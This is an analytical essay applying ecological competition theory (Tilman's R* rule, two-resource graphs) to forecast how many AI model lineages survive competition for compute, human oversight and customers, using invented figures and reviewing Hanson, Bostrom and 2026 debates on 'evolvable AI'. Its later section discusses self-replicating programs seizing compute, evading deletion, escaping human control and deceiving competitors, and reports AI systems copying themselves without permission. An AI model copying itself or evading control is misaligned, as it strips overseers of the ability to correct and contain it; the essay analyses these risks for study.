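*Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes the top few clans slowly taking a larger share of jobs and capital as people learn which clans do which jobs best and find further adjustments to emulated minds, and as some clans happen to accumulate more capital than others. Hanson does not claim that the process ends with a single clan, so the view that one AI lineage will take everything goes further than his.

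### Bostrom's crowded future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a similar world in *Superintelligence*. He calls it a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly and that governments regulate little but protect property rights strongly. Human workers then earn about what the substitutes cost, which may be too little to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income.

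Bostrom also argues that if new minds receive resources from a common pool, those resources would probably become scarce, because selection favours whatever reproduces most and the population would grow until it reached their limit. He thinks this would happen eventually even without AI, but sooner with it, because programs reproduce much faster than people. The outcome is avoidable if each new mind's resources have to come from its parent's wealth.

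One participant in the reading group suggested that everyone could stay ahead of scarcity if humans spread through the universe faster than their numbers grew. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can keep doubling. Between the tenth and twentieth years of such an expansion, the volume would increase eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would increase 1,024-fold. The reply is correct as long as the population keeps doubling, which requires either a common pool or copies that earn enough to pay for themselves.

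*Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of the chapter, covers how competition might change the minds themselves. They might hand more and more of their thinking to outside services and so become less distinct from one another. They might even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them earn wages. Bostrom thus gives reasons to expect crowding and strong selection for earning power, but he does not say how many lineages would remain.

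### From R* to a price for compute

The online essay *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* treats population growth and market pricing as one law. A wild population grows until food, habitat or disease stops it, and the price of a good moves until supply meets demand. The essay's example is pets, since a dog is both an animal adapted to human company and a product that breeders supply to buyers. The comparison is reasonable, but the essay doesn't predict which of two competitors survives, as the R* rule does.

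Neither Hanson nor Bostrom takes the step from R* to prices. The translation that follows is a reconstruction, and all its figures are invented.

In a chemostat, scarcity shows up as a low concentration. In a market for compute, it shows up as a high price. The species that survives is the one that can live with the lowest concentration, so the AI lineage that survives should be the one that can live with the highest price. Its break-even bid is the most that it can pay for a chip-hour, meaning one processor for one hour, and still cover its costs:

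break-even bid = (payment per task − other costs per task) ÷ chip-hours per task

A lineage's bid here means the bid of whoever runs it. If a chip-hour's price is below the break-even bid, each additional copy makes money and the operator can afford more, but if the price is above it, each copy loses money and the operator has to shut some down. The break-even bid therefore plays the same role as R*, except that the highest bid wins rather than the lowest, because a high price corresponds to a low concentration.

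Suppose customers pay $2 for a task, and two lineages do it equally well. Lineage A uses 0.5 chip-hours per task and has $0.20 of other costs. Lineage B uses 0.3 chip-hours but has $0.50 of other costs, perhaps because people have to check more of its work. A breaks even at a bid of ($2.00 − $0.20) ÷ 0.5 = $3.60 per chip-hour, and B at ($2.00 − $0.50) ÷ 0.3 = $5.00 per chip-hour.

If A is alone and chips are scarce, its operators bid against one another until a chip-hour costs $3.60 and A breaks even. When B arrives, a task costs it $1.58 at that price, so B's operators make $0.42 on each one and rent more chips. To get them, they offer slightly more than $3.60, at which A loses money on every task. A's operators give up their chips as their rental agreements end, and B's operators take them over. If B is established first and the price is $5.00, A cannot enter, because each task would cost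 it $2.70 and earn $2.00.

The price operators pay to run B depends on how many of them there are. If they compete freely, they bid the price up to $5.00 and the chip owners receive the entire gain. If one company controls every copy of B, it needs to offer only a little more than $3.60 and can keep almost $1.40 per chip-hour. That margin is B's lead over its nearest rival, as in Hanson's calculation for the best clan.

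The winner need not use the fewest chip-hours. A third lineage might need a full chip-hour and $1 of other costs for each task, but do better work that customers pay $8 for. Its break-even bid would be $7 per chip-hour, and it would displace B even though it used more than three times as much compute per task. When compute is scarce, the lineage that earns the most per chip-hour after its other costs survives. This is the same as being the cheapest only if all the lineages do work of equal value.

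### Cheapest depends on what is scarce

Now suppose that chips are plentiful at $1 an hour, but customers want only a limited number of tasks done. Each task then costs A $0.70 and B $0.80. A's operator can charge $0.75 and still make a profit, while B would lose five cents on every task at that price. A therefore outcompetes B, even though it lost to B when compute was the scarce resource.

| Price of a chip-hour | A's cost per task | B's cost per task | Cheaper lineage |
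|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.80 | A |
| $1.50 | $0.95 | $0.95 | Neither |
| $3.60 | $2.00 | $1.58 | B |
| $5.00 | $2.70 | $2.00 | B |

The ranking switches at $1.50. Below that price, B's savings on compute are too small to offset its higher costs elsewhere. Similarly, the two invented species in the worked example of the R* rule switched ranks when their losses passed a certain level.

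The price customers pay per task can also reverse the order, even if compute remains scarce. At $2 a task, B has the higher break-even bid. At $0.95 the two bids are equal, and at $0.90 A can bid $1.40 and B only $1.33. In this example, a fall in the price of AI work would therefore shift the advantage from the lineage that saves on chips to the one that saves on everything else.

A forecast that the cheapest lineage will win is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which resource is scarce. The forecasts in the Cedar Creek grass experiments likewise depended on choosing the right form of nitrogen. The market version also requires that every lineage be able to buy the same chip-hours at the same price, a condition similar to good mixing in a chemostat. Otherwise, the lineage with the highest break-even bid may not get the chips.

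### The argument about training costs

The costs so far cover only running an existing model. Training it also costs money, and Hanson argued about this with a commenter on *Boost For Being Best*.

The commenter's argument on Overcoming Bias is close to the R* rule. When processor time becomes free, its owner auctions it to the highest bidder. Many ems would bid all their earnings, because otherwise they would not run at all. If an em earns more than its processor time costs, similar ems, perhaps its own copies, will undercut it a cent at a time until the wage equals that cost. Only the most productive ems can win such auctions, and "The rest are dead." The commenter therefore rejected the suggestion in Hanson's book that wages would be about double the cost of hardware.

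Hanson (identified by his remark that he "did write a whole book on this") replied that clans would stop their members from undercutting one another. A clan would pay for its members' training and marketing and take a fraction of their wages in return. A member could make a copy for a new job only if the job paid enough to cover that fraction. Clans without such contracts could not recover their fixed costs and would go bankrupt, leaving only the clans that enforce them.

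The commenter was not persuaded, because contracts have to be enforced and a copy facing deletion has little to lose by breaking one. A single escaped copy willing to work for less could found a new clan and destroy the old clan's profit margin. Hanson had given a similar warning in 1994, that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies.

This part of the dispute looks different for AI agents, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers decides how many copies run and what they charge, and needs no contract with them. The escaped copy corresponds to a stolen model, or to one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that define it) so that anyone with enough chips can run it. The commenter's prediction is more convincing for these models, because no single owner can keep the price high.

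Numbers help to show how far each side is right. Suppose that training cost $500 million for A and $100 million for B, and that each expects to do a billion tasks before its model goes out of date. Training then adds $0.50 to each of A's tasks and $0.10 to each of B's. With compute at $1 a chip-hour, the full costs are:

| Lineage | Running cost per task | Training cost per task | Full cost per task |
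|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| B | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Once both models are trained, their owners can't recover the training money by leaving chips idle. Each owner gains from any task that pays more than the model's running cost, which is $0.70 for A and $0.80 for B. A's owner can therefore charge just under $0.80 and take all the work, even though A's full cost is higher. If many operators can run A, they compete the price down to $0.70 and nobody recovers any of the $500 million. This is the commenter's result, with pay equal to the running cost.

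If one company controls all of A's copies, it can hold the price just below $0.80 and collect up to $100 million over a billion tasks, but it still loses at least $400 million. Hanson's contracts would prevent A's copies from undercutting one another, but B could still undercut A at any price above $0.80. Controlling its own copies therefore lets an owner keep only its cost advantage over the nearest rival, as Hanson calculated for the best clan. Together, his two arguments imply that an owner with a close rival can recover the cost of training only if its advantage per task, multiplied by the number of tasks, is larger than that cost.

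B meets this condition when compute is the scarce resource. It makes about $0.42 on each task while the price of a chip-hour stays just above A's limit of $3.60. Over a billion tasks, it makes $420 million, more than four times its training cost. Including training lowers the break-even bids for a chip-hour to $2.60 for A and $4.67 for B, so B can outbid A whether or not training is counted. In this example, running cost and full cost favor different lineages only when customers are the scarce resource.

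### Successors, scale and arriving first

A lineage includes its successors, so its survival also depends on whether someone pays to train the next model when the present one goes out of date. If that training costs the same as before and brings in the same amount of work, a successor to B covers its full cost at any price above $0.90 a task, while a successor to A needs more than $1.20. At a price between the two, investors have a reason to continue only B's lineage, even though A's present model took all the work because it costs less to run.

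Which model has the lower full cost depends on how much work there is. Over four billion tasks instead of one billion, training adds $0.125 to each of A's tasks and $0.025 to each of B's, and both have a full cost of $0.825. Over ten billion tasks, A costs $0.75 and B $0.81. A large enough market therefore favours the model that is expensive to train and cheap to run. It also favours concentration, because lineages that divide the work each spread their training costs over fewer tasks. If A and B shared four billion tasks equally, their full costs would rise to $0.95 and $0.85 per task.

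In the R* model, the order of arrival doesn't affect the winner, because an alga's R* is the same whether the vessel contains a thousand of its kind or a billion. Training costs, which have no counterpart in that model, can make the order matter. If A comes first, an investor won't pay to train B, because A can be sold for less than B's running cost. If B comes first, an investor considering A knows that B's owner will keep selling at any price above $0.80. A can therefore earn at most $0.10 a task above its running cost, and needs at least five billion tasks to recover its $500 million training cost. In a smaller market, whichever model comes first keeps the customers, even in markets of four to five billion tasks, where A has the lower full cost.

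Hanson wrote in 1994 that the earliest uploads might have a similar advantage if making an upload cost much more than copying one. The first few might stay ahead of later arrivals because they would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. The advantage would be less permanent for AI lineages, since a trained model goes out of date and its owner must pay for training again. A rival with a lower full cost then has another chance to enter.

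## Second view: several scarce resources leave room for several lineages

In the invented example of lineages A and B, A won when customers were scarce and B won when compute was scarce. Both can be scarce at once. Suppose customers want 1,000 tasks done and only 400 chip-hours are available. A needs 0.5 chip-hours per task, so it could not do all the work. B needs only 0.3, so it could do all the work, but 100 chip-hours would then be idle and the price of a chip-hour would fall. Below $1.50 a chip-hour, A becomes cheaper than B and starts taking its work. The market settles when each does 500 tasks, at $1.50 a chip-hour and $0.95 a task, where both exactly cover their running costs. With fewer than 300 chip-hours, only B would get work, and with more than 500, only A would.

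On the second view, AI lineages will usually compete in conditions like these, and several will persist because each does best on a different scarce resource. The theory behind this view also comes from Tilman, who used a graph to work out when two species can coexist on the same two nutrients.

### Tilman's graph for two resources

The graph has one axis for each resource, for instance phosphate along the bottom and silicate up the side, so each point is a possible combination of concentrations in the water. A diatom needs both nutrients and cannot replace one with the other. Tilman calls such resources essential, and assumes that whichever is scarcer relative to the diatom's needs sets its growth rate.

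The diatom's growth equals its losses along an L-shaped line of zero net growth. The upright of the L stands at the diatom's R* for phosphate, and the foot lies at its R* for silicate. The population grows above and to the right of the L, where both nutrients exceed their R*, and shrinks below or to the left of it.

Predicting the outcome also requires the ratio in which each species consumes the two nutrients, and the supply point, which marks the levels the nutrients would reach if nothing consumed them. When a species lives alone, its consumption moves the nutrient levels away from the supply point, and the inflow moves them back towards it. The population stops growing when the two balance, at a point on the L. That point is where the L meets a straight line drawn down from the supply point with a slope equal to the species' consumption ratio. Phosphate limits the species if the line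 meets the upright of the L, and silicate does if it meets the foot.

When two species compete, a species whose L lies entirely inside the other's has the lower R* for both nutrients and wins wherever either can live. If each species has the lower R* for a different nutrient, the two Ls cross, and both populations can hold steady at the crossing point. Whether they settle there depends on how each species consumes the two nutrients and on the supply of each nutrient.

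For the crossing point to be stable, each species must consume relatively more of the nutrient that more limits its own growth. A species that becomes unusually common then uses up mostly what it needs itself, and so holds itself back more than its rival. If the consumption patterns were the other way round, a species that became common would mostly deprive its rival, and would keep increasing until the rival disappeared. The starting numbers would then decide the winner. Tilman notes that a species might gain by such hoarding: by taking more than it needs of the resource that limits its rival, it can exclude the rival from habitats where both could otherwise live. (His proof of stability also requires that small changes in availability change what each individual consumes only slightly.)

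For both species to persist, the supply point must also fall inside a wedge that opens outwards from the crossing point. Each edge of the wedge follows the proportions in which one of the species consumes the two nutrients. Outside the wedge, one nutrient is too scarce relative to the other, and the better competitor for the scarcer nutrient excludes the other species.

### Two diatoms on phosphate and silicate

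Tilman tested these predictions with the freshwater diatoms *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* and published the results in 1976 and 1977. He later described the work as the first experimental demonstration that theory could predict how species would interact.

Each diatom is better at obtaining a different nutrient. According to the half-saturation constants in *Phytoplankton and Primary Production* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, *Asterionella* needs about a sixth as much phosphate as *Cyclotella* to reach half its maximum growth rate, while *Cyclotella* needs little more than a third as much silicate as *Asterionella*. For every unit of phosphate, *Asterionella* takes up 87 units of silicate and *Cyclotella* takes up 6.2.

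At losses of 0.25 a day, the two lines of zero net growth cross at 0.2 micromoles of phosphate and 1.9 micromoles of silicate per litre. If the inflow contains 1 micromole of phosphate per litre, that is 0.8 more than at the crossing point. The wedge's edges are therefore at 1.9 + 6.2 × 0.8, or about 7 micromoles of silicate per litre, and 1.9 + 87 × 0.8, or about 71.

| Silicate supplied with 1 micromole of phosphate per litre | Predicted outcome |
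|---|---|
| Less than about 7 micromoles | *Cyclotella* wins |
| About 7 to 71 micromoles | Both persist |
| More than about 71 micromoles | *Asterionella* wins |

In the middle range, silicate limits *Asterionella* and phosphate limits *Cyclotella*. The crossing point is stable because each species consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it.

Tilman grew the two diatoms together at several supply points on both sides of each boundary and inside the wedge, and reported close agreement with the predictions. He also used the theory to predict their relative abundance in Lake Michigan, and it explained over 70 percent of the variation along a natural gradient of the two nutrients. For the lake, he had to assume that both species suffered the same losses and that the measured nutrient levels were close to steady.

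Later tests fit the theory less neatly. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, tested every pairing of the four species, and the results "often agreed" with the graph. Still, the prediction that the winner changes with the ratio of resources was well supported in the count by Miller and colleagues.

The resource ratio at which the winner changes depends on which competitors are present. Sommer (1994), in *The impact of light intensity and daylength on silicate and nitrate competition*, grew 11 species of marine algae together at ratios of silicate to nitrate from 16:1 to 124:1. No diatoms persisted at 16:1, and only diatoms persisted above 31:1. In the southern North Sea, however, diatoms had dominated the spring growth at ratios of only 1:1 or 2:1. Sommer thought the most likely explanation was that his diatoms needed unusually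 large amounts of silicate.

### How many competitors can persist

By the same reasoning, there can be no more species at equilibrium than limiting resources, however many resources there are. A population is steady only if its growth equals its losses, which gives one equation for each species, and the unknowns are the resource levels. Three species on two resources give three equations in two unknowns, which have a common solution only by coincidence. On the graph, three lines of zero net growth rarely pass through a single point. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins argued for a limit of this kind in 1964, and Simon Levin gave it a more general form in 1970.

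Sommer's cultures roughly followed the limit. All 11 species grew at first, but after five weeks one to three of them made up 95 percent of the cell volume in each culture. Silicate and nitrate should support only two species, so cultures with three exceeded the limit, although some losing species were still declining when the experiment ended.

Natural waters contain many more species than this. The plankton of a single lake usually includes several common species and many rare ones. Ecologists call this puzzle the paradox of the plankton. *Phytoplankton and Primary Production* calls Tilman's result only a partial answer and lists others, such as conditions that change before exclusion is complete and animals that graze on some algae more than others.

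The limit applies only to populations that settle at constant numbers. Armstrong and McGehee showed in *Competitive Exclusion* (1980) that species can outnumber resources when populations keep rising and falling. Species can also outnumber resources when many lines of zero net growth pass through one point, a coincidence that the counting argument sets aside. Posfai, Taillefumier and Wingreen (2017), in *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem*, gave every species the same total budget for taking up nutrients and let species differ only in how they divided it. Under that constraint the lines can meet in this way, and many more species than nutrients can persist.

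Variation from place to place allows more species to coexist without any such coincidence. Tilman graphed five species in which the best competitor for one nutrient is the worst for the other, with the rest ranked in between. At most two can persist at any one supply point, but each neighbouring pair persists over its own range of supply ratios. A habitat whose supply ratio varies enough from spot to spot could therefore contain all five, and in principle an unlimited number of species. Tilman expected the most species in moderately poor habitats, where a given amount of variation covers more of these ranges.

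Enriching a habitat can reduce the number of limiting resources. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012), in *The nutrient-load hypothesis*, added competition for light to the two-nutrient model. When nutrients are scarce, their ratio determines which species persist. When both are abundant, the algae grow so dense that they shade one another, and the best competitor for light can exclude the rest whatever the nutrient ratio. Between these extremes, various pairs and trios of species coexist in the model, and for some sets of species the outcome depends on which arrived first.

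### A worked example with compute and human oversight

This example applies Tilman's reasoning to AI lineages, using invented figures. Suppose a market has 100 units of compute and 60 units of human oversight, which is the time people spend checking the lineages' work. Every completed task earns 1, and the lineages have no other costs.

| Lineage | Compute per task | Oversight per task |
|---|---|---|
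| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

X perhaps generates several answers and compares them before anyone sees the result, while Y produces one answer and leaves more of the checking to people. If x and y are the numbers of tasks they complete, and both inputs are fully used, then

2x + y = 100

x + 2y = 60

The solution is 46.7 tasks for X and 6.7 for Y. For both to break even, the price of compute, p, and the price of oversight, q, must satisfy

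2p + q = 1

p + 2q = 1

so each input costs 1/3. These equations correspond to the lines of zero net growth, and their solution to the point where the lines cross. The lines are straight here instead of L-shaped because cheap oversight can offset expensive compute in a lineage's accounts, even though it cannot replace compute in the work itself.

The arrangement is stable for the same reason as with the diatoms. If X expands beyond 46.7 tasks, it raises the price of compute. X's costs then rise more than Y's, because X uses twice as much compute per task. If Y becomes rare, the price of oversight falls, which reduces Y's costs more than X's and lets Y recover.

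If the supply of oversight is 40 instead of 60, only X remains. It completes 40 tasks and leaves 20 units of compute idle, so compute becomes free and oversight costs 1. Y would then pay 2 for the oversight each task needs and earn only 1 for the task. In general, both lineages persist if the supply of oversight is between half and twice the supply of compute.

Y is close to that boundary even with oversight at 60. For every three additional units of compute, X completes two more tasks and Y completes one fewer, because X's extra tasks use oversight that Y needs. If compute grew by 20 percent, from 100 to 120, and oversight stayed the same, Y would disappear. A market with two scarce inputs can therefore lose a lineage just because one input becomes more plentiful.

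Both lineages survive when compute and oversight increase together, but only while there are enough customers. With twice as much of each input, X and Y would complete 106.7 tasks together. If customers wanted only 80, X could do them all with compute and oversight left over. X and Y would then compete only for customers, much as algae in enriched water compete for light.

A newcomer, Z, needs 1.4 units of each input per task. At the original prices a task costs Z 0.93, so Z makes a profit and expands. Prices move until X and Z both break even, with compute at 0.29 and oversight at 0.43. At those prices a task costs Y 1.14, so Y has to leave. X ends with 40 tasks and Z with 14.3. There are still two lineages, as the general limit requires, but Z, a generalist, has replaced Y, a specialist.

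Z would have displaced X instead if oversight had been more plentiful:

| Oversight supplied with 100 units of compute | Without Z | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | X | X |
| 60 | X and Y | X and Z |
| 150 | X and Y | Y and Z |
| 250 | Y | Y |

All three lineages could survive if there were two separate regions, one with 60 units of oversight and one with 150, and neither compute nor oversight moved between them. If the regions traded freely, they would have a combined 200 units of compute and 210 of oversight, and only Y and Z would survive. Barriers to trade can therefore preserve a lineage, just as differences in soil between patches can preserve a plant species.

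If Z had needed exactly 1.5 units of each input, it would have broken even at the original prices, and all three lineages could have shared one market. Posfai and colleagues built this coincidence into their model. Here it would require every lineage to use exactly three units of input per task in total. There is no obvious reason why AI developers would all face such an exact constraint, and any developer who reduced the total below three units in the right proportions would break it.

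The limit also applies to the number of ways of working, and one lineage may work in several ways. *Asterionella* cannot turn into *Cyclotella* when silicate runs short, but the owner of X might run it with fewer attempts and more human checking, so that it used the same inputs as Y. A single lineage could then fill both places. Two scarce inputs leave room for two lineages only if doing well on one input makes a lineage worse on the other, and the owner cannot avoid that trade-off by running the same model in two ways.

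### When prices reduce everything to one cost

An operator pays for compute and oversight in money, but their prices, and so each lineage's cost per task, depend on which lineages are running. A lineage that is cheaper at one set of prices therefore need not exclude the other. At prices of 1/3, X and Y both cost 1 per task. At any other prices, with supplies fixed, the cheaper lineage would expand and bid up the price of the input it uses most until the two cost the same again.

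The objection is correct when the lineages cannot affect the prices. Suppose suppliers will provide any amount of compute at 0.25 a unit and any amount of oversight at 0.40. X then costs 0.90 per task and Y costs 1.05. Expanding does not raise the price of X's inputs, so X stays cheaper than Y and takes all the customers, who are the only scarce resource in this case.

If only one supply is fixed, there is again room for only one lineage. Suppose compute stays at 100 units and operators can hire any amount of oversight at 0.30 per unit. X's break-even bid for compute, the most it can pay for a unit and still cover its costs, is 0.35, and Y's is 0.40, so Y takes all the compute. If oversight costs 0.40 instead, the bids are 0.30 and 0.20 and X takes it all, so the price of oversight still affects which lineage wins.

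The number of lineages that can persist therefore depends on how many inputs become more expensive as lineages use more of them. That number can change over time because high prices for chips or reviewers give people a reason to build more factories or train more reviewers, whereas the inflow to a chemostat is fixed by the experimenter. Two lineages may share a market for years because the supplies of chips and reviewers are both slow to grow. If supply caught up and both prices fell back to the cost of production, the cheaper lineage would begin to displace the other. How long the two coexist depends on whichever is slower, the growth in supply or the displacement.

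### Which inputs are separate resources

An AI lineage needs many things, but a lot of them would not count as separate resources. Tilman defines a resource as something a population both benefits from and uses up. Resources can help two lineages coexist only if they are also available in varying proportions and the lineages differ in how much of each they need.

Tilman describes a 1960s experiment that shows how to tell which resources are limiting. A researcher fertilised dune vegetation at Braunton Burrows with nitrogen, potassium or phosphorus alone. Of the ten plant species present in more than trace amounts, four increased with nitrogen, one with phosphorus and one with potassium. None of the six responded to more than one nutrient. The equivalent test for AI would be to increase the supply of one input and see which lineages expand. In the worked example, more compute expands X and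 more oversight expands Y, so different inputs limit the two lineages. If the same lineage expanded whichever input was increased, the test would give no evidence of room for a second lineage.

Memory is part of the hardware that an operator rents, so it may not be a separate resource from compute. Suppose that each chip supplies one unit of memory and one of processing. One lineage needs two units of memory and one of processing per task, and another needs the reverse. If they cannot share chips, each needs two chips per task, and they compete for a single resource, the chip. If they can share, three chips complete one task for each lineage, or 1.5 chips per task. Memory and processing then have their own prices, and each lineage can use what the other leaves idle. Whether memory counts as a second resource depends partly on how data centres divide up their machines.

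Electricity is similar. A lineage that needs little power per chip-hour has an advantage where power is short. But if every running chip draws about the same power, lineages use chips and power in about the same ratio, so the two act as one resource. They are separate resources only if lineages or their hardware differ in how much work they get from a unit of power.

What looks like one resource can also turn out to be several. Burson (2019) describes algae that stably coexist on one limiting nutrient because they use different parts of the light spectrum. An ecologist who measured only total light would miss this difference. Counting only chip-hours could miss a similar difference if some lineages need many chips with fast connections between them and others can run on scattered chips that nobody else wants.

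Data fits Tilman's definition poorly because training a model on a text doesn't use the text up, just as algae don't use up warmth. An exclusive licence keeps the data from competitors, but the data is then more like a private territory than a shared nutrient.

A hospital that trusts one lineage can also trust another, so trust is not a shared resource that gets used up either. It is better understood as a trait that determines which customers a lineage can serve. But the limited time of the people who inspect and certify models is a resource in the full sense, like the oversight in the example.

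Differences in customer demand are the most plausible reason several lineages could coexist. A contract that one lineage fulfils is no longer available to another, and demand for legal work does not turn into demand for chemistry. However, a lineage can live on either kind of work alone, which makes them what Tilman calls substitutable resources rather than essential ones. His results for substitutable resources are less favourable to diversity than those for essential resources. If each species feeds at any moment only on whichever of two resources lets it grow faster, at most two such species can persist, however much the habitat varies.

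A lineage that is best at both kinds of work would exclude the other, just as a species with the lower R* for both nutrients excludes its rival. Hanson's expectation that different clans would dominate different occupations likewise depended on the best lawyer not being the best engineer. For AI, coexistence depends on whether training a model to do better legal work makes it worse at chemistry, or costs enough that a separate model for each is cheaper. If a general model can match the specialists at little extra cost, many kinds of customer may still support only one lineage.

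### Learners that divided up the conditions

In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) used a computer simulation to test whether competition alone makes learners specialise. Eight learners, all much simpler than AI agents, competed to make predictions about six subjects, including cryptocurrency prices, the weather and city traffic. Each subject had four to six conditions, such as rising, falling, flat and volatile markets, and each learner chose one of five forecasting methods in every round. Only the learner with the best score updated what it had learned.

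All the learners started out identical. Each had a set of weights, one for each condition, and winning a round increased the winner's weight for the condition in that round. Li measured specialisation with an index based on these weights:

specialisation = 1 − H/log R

Here R is the number of conditions, and H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal. The index is 0 when a learner weights all conditions equally and 1 when it puts all its weight on one condition.

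| Setting | Average index | A learner with this index, if there are four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the learner's preferred condition | 0.75 | About 93 percent of its weight on one condition |
| No bonus | 0.33 | About 70 percent |
| Methods chosen at random | 0.13 | About 53 percent |

The bonus raised a learner's score in the condition where it already had the most weight. This rewarded specialisation directly, so the relevant result for the second view is the one without the bonus. Li attributes that result to early luck, because a learner that happens to win in one condition learns which method works there, then wins there more often and extends its lead, while the losers learn nothing from the round.

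That process differs from the one on Tilman's graph, where species coexist because those better at obtaining one nutrient are worse at obtaining another. Li's learners keep separate records of what works in each condition, so a learner that improves in rising markets gets no worse in falling ones. One learner could in principle become the best in every condition. The rule that only winners learn is the main thing that prevents this. That rule has no close equivalent among AI companies, since a company whose model loses a contract can still study the task and train on it.

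Li reports that the specialised populations performed 26.5 percent better on average than populations in which every learner always used the single best method. Li acknowledges that the comparison leaves out a generalist that switches to the best method for each condition. Such a generalist would be the specialists' strongest competitor. Another limitation is that, although the six subjects come from real records, the step-by-step example in Li's appendix calculates each reward from a preset table of how well each method suits each condition, plus some random noise.

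Li reports an index below 0.10 when there was only one condition, which fits the idea that competitors need different conditions to divide among themselves. The figure is hard to interpret, because Li also notes that under the formula each learner would count as highly specialised in that one condition.

The simulation cannot show how many lineages would survive, because no learner leaves the population. A learner that never wins stays in with the knowledge it started with, whereas a lineage that earns nothing would lose its chips. A closer test would charge every learner for its computing time, remove those that could not pay, and let the losers learn too. It would also include a generalist and vary how much a learner's skill in one condition reduces its skill in the others.

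## Third view: whoever allocates or seizes compute decides, whatever each lineage costs

The third view puts more weight on the people and companies that control the chips. A costly lineage may survive because its owner prefers it, because it runs on chips that no rival can rent, or because its abilities attract money and machines faster than it uses them up. The first two views treat AI lineages much like algae, which can't fence off phosphate and have no one deciding which cells divide. In those views, lineages bid for chip-hours in an open market, and those that can't cover their costs disappear.

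### People choose what to copy

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. A company that tests a hundred versions of a model and releases the best one fits the first scenario, while a program that spread from server to server without anyone choosing it would fit the second.

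The R* rule describes an ecosystem, where consumption and losses alone determine the outcome. But a breeder can keep alive a variety that would die out without help, as farmers do when they weed and fertilise a crop.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, had already drawn a similar distinction between domesticated AI and AI that has "gone feral", based on who controls its reproduction. By that standard, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* counts house cats as only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. Boudry and Friederich accept that highly capable AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies, but they dispute that competition between AI companies already amounts to unsupervised reproduction.

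Boudry answered the PNAS paper in a May 2026 Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and in a shorter commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", which PNAS published in July. One disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and then tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his essay, Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but it doesn't select for agents that use little computing time. If test scores decide, an agent that fixes a few more bugs can win however much computing time it uses.

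Müller and colleagues also argue that control is already dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and he thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that one type of AI will prevail. That argument supports the second view as much as the third, because lineages that please different people can coexist.

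The two sides also disagree on whether breeders will stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers mostly selected traits that had no effect on their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape. Boudry points to chess computers, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that until recently all breeders worked this way. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because a rare fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dangerous dog is a single animal.

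Neither side makes a forecast about cost, but their positions imply different ones. On Boudry's account, low cost is one trait among many, and breeders will select for it when they pay the bills and can't get something they value more. Payment rules can select for low cost. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged agents for the text they generated, and the leading founding lineage averaged 93 percent of the final population. When they fined agents for wrong answers instead, the leading lineage averaged 47 percent.

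In an ecosystem, Müller and colleagues would expect selection for efficient replication, which is different from doing work cheaply. A program that copies itself on stolen machines needs no customers and pays nothing for a chip-hour. It is limited by how much compute it can seize and how often somebody deletes it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

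Deletion fits into the R* formula as the loss rate m. Suppose two programs both have a maximum growth rate of 1 a day. The lean one has a K of 1 but loses half its copies to defenders each day, so its R* is 1. The greedy one has a K of 4 but loses only a tenth of its copies, so its R* is 0.44 and it excludes the lean one. The rule can therefore cover evasion, but not the cheating, parasitism and deception that Müller and colleagues also expect among self-copying programs, because those harm or exploit a competitor directly.

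Researchers disagree about whether such conditions are near. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, though they grant that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, and defenders to keep them in check much as they do computer viruses. Both sides want to restrict self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

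As long as people choose which models to run, cost affects the choice through their budgets. A company that keeps a costly model because it is obedient, or because its engineers are proud of it, earns less than it could. If it wastes enough money, it can no longer develop or deploy models, so the organisations that select models are themselves under selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human and AI populations, lists selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI among the complications it leaves out.

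### Owners can keep compute for their own models

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) says domesticated AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". A company that owns both a data centre and a model can run the model there and refuse to rent the chips to anyone else, even a rival that bids more. This can be compared to plants competing for light, although applying that comparison to compute is a reconstruction and the figures below are invented.

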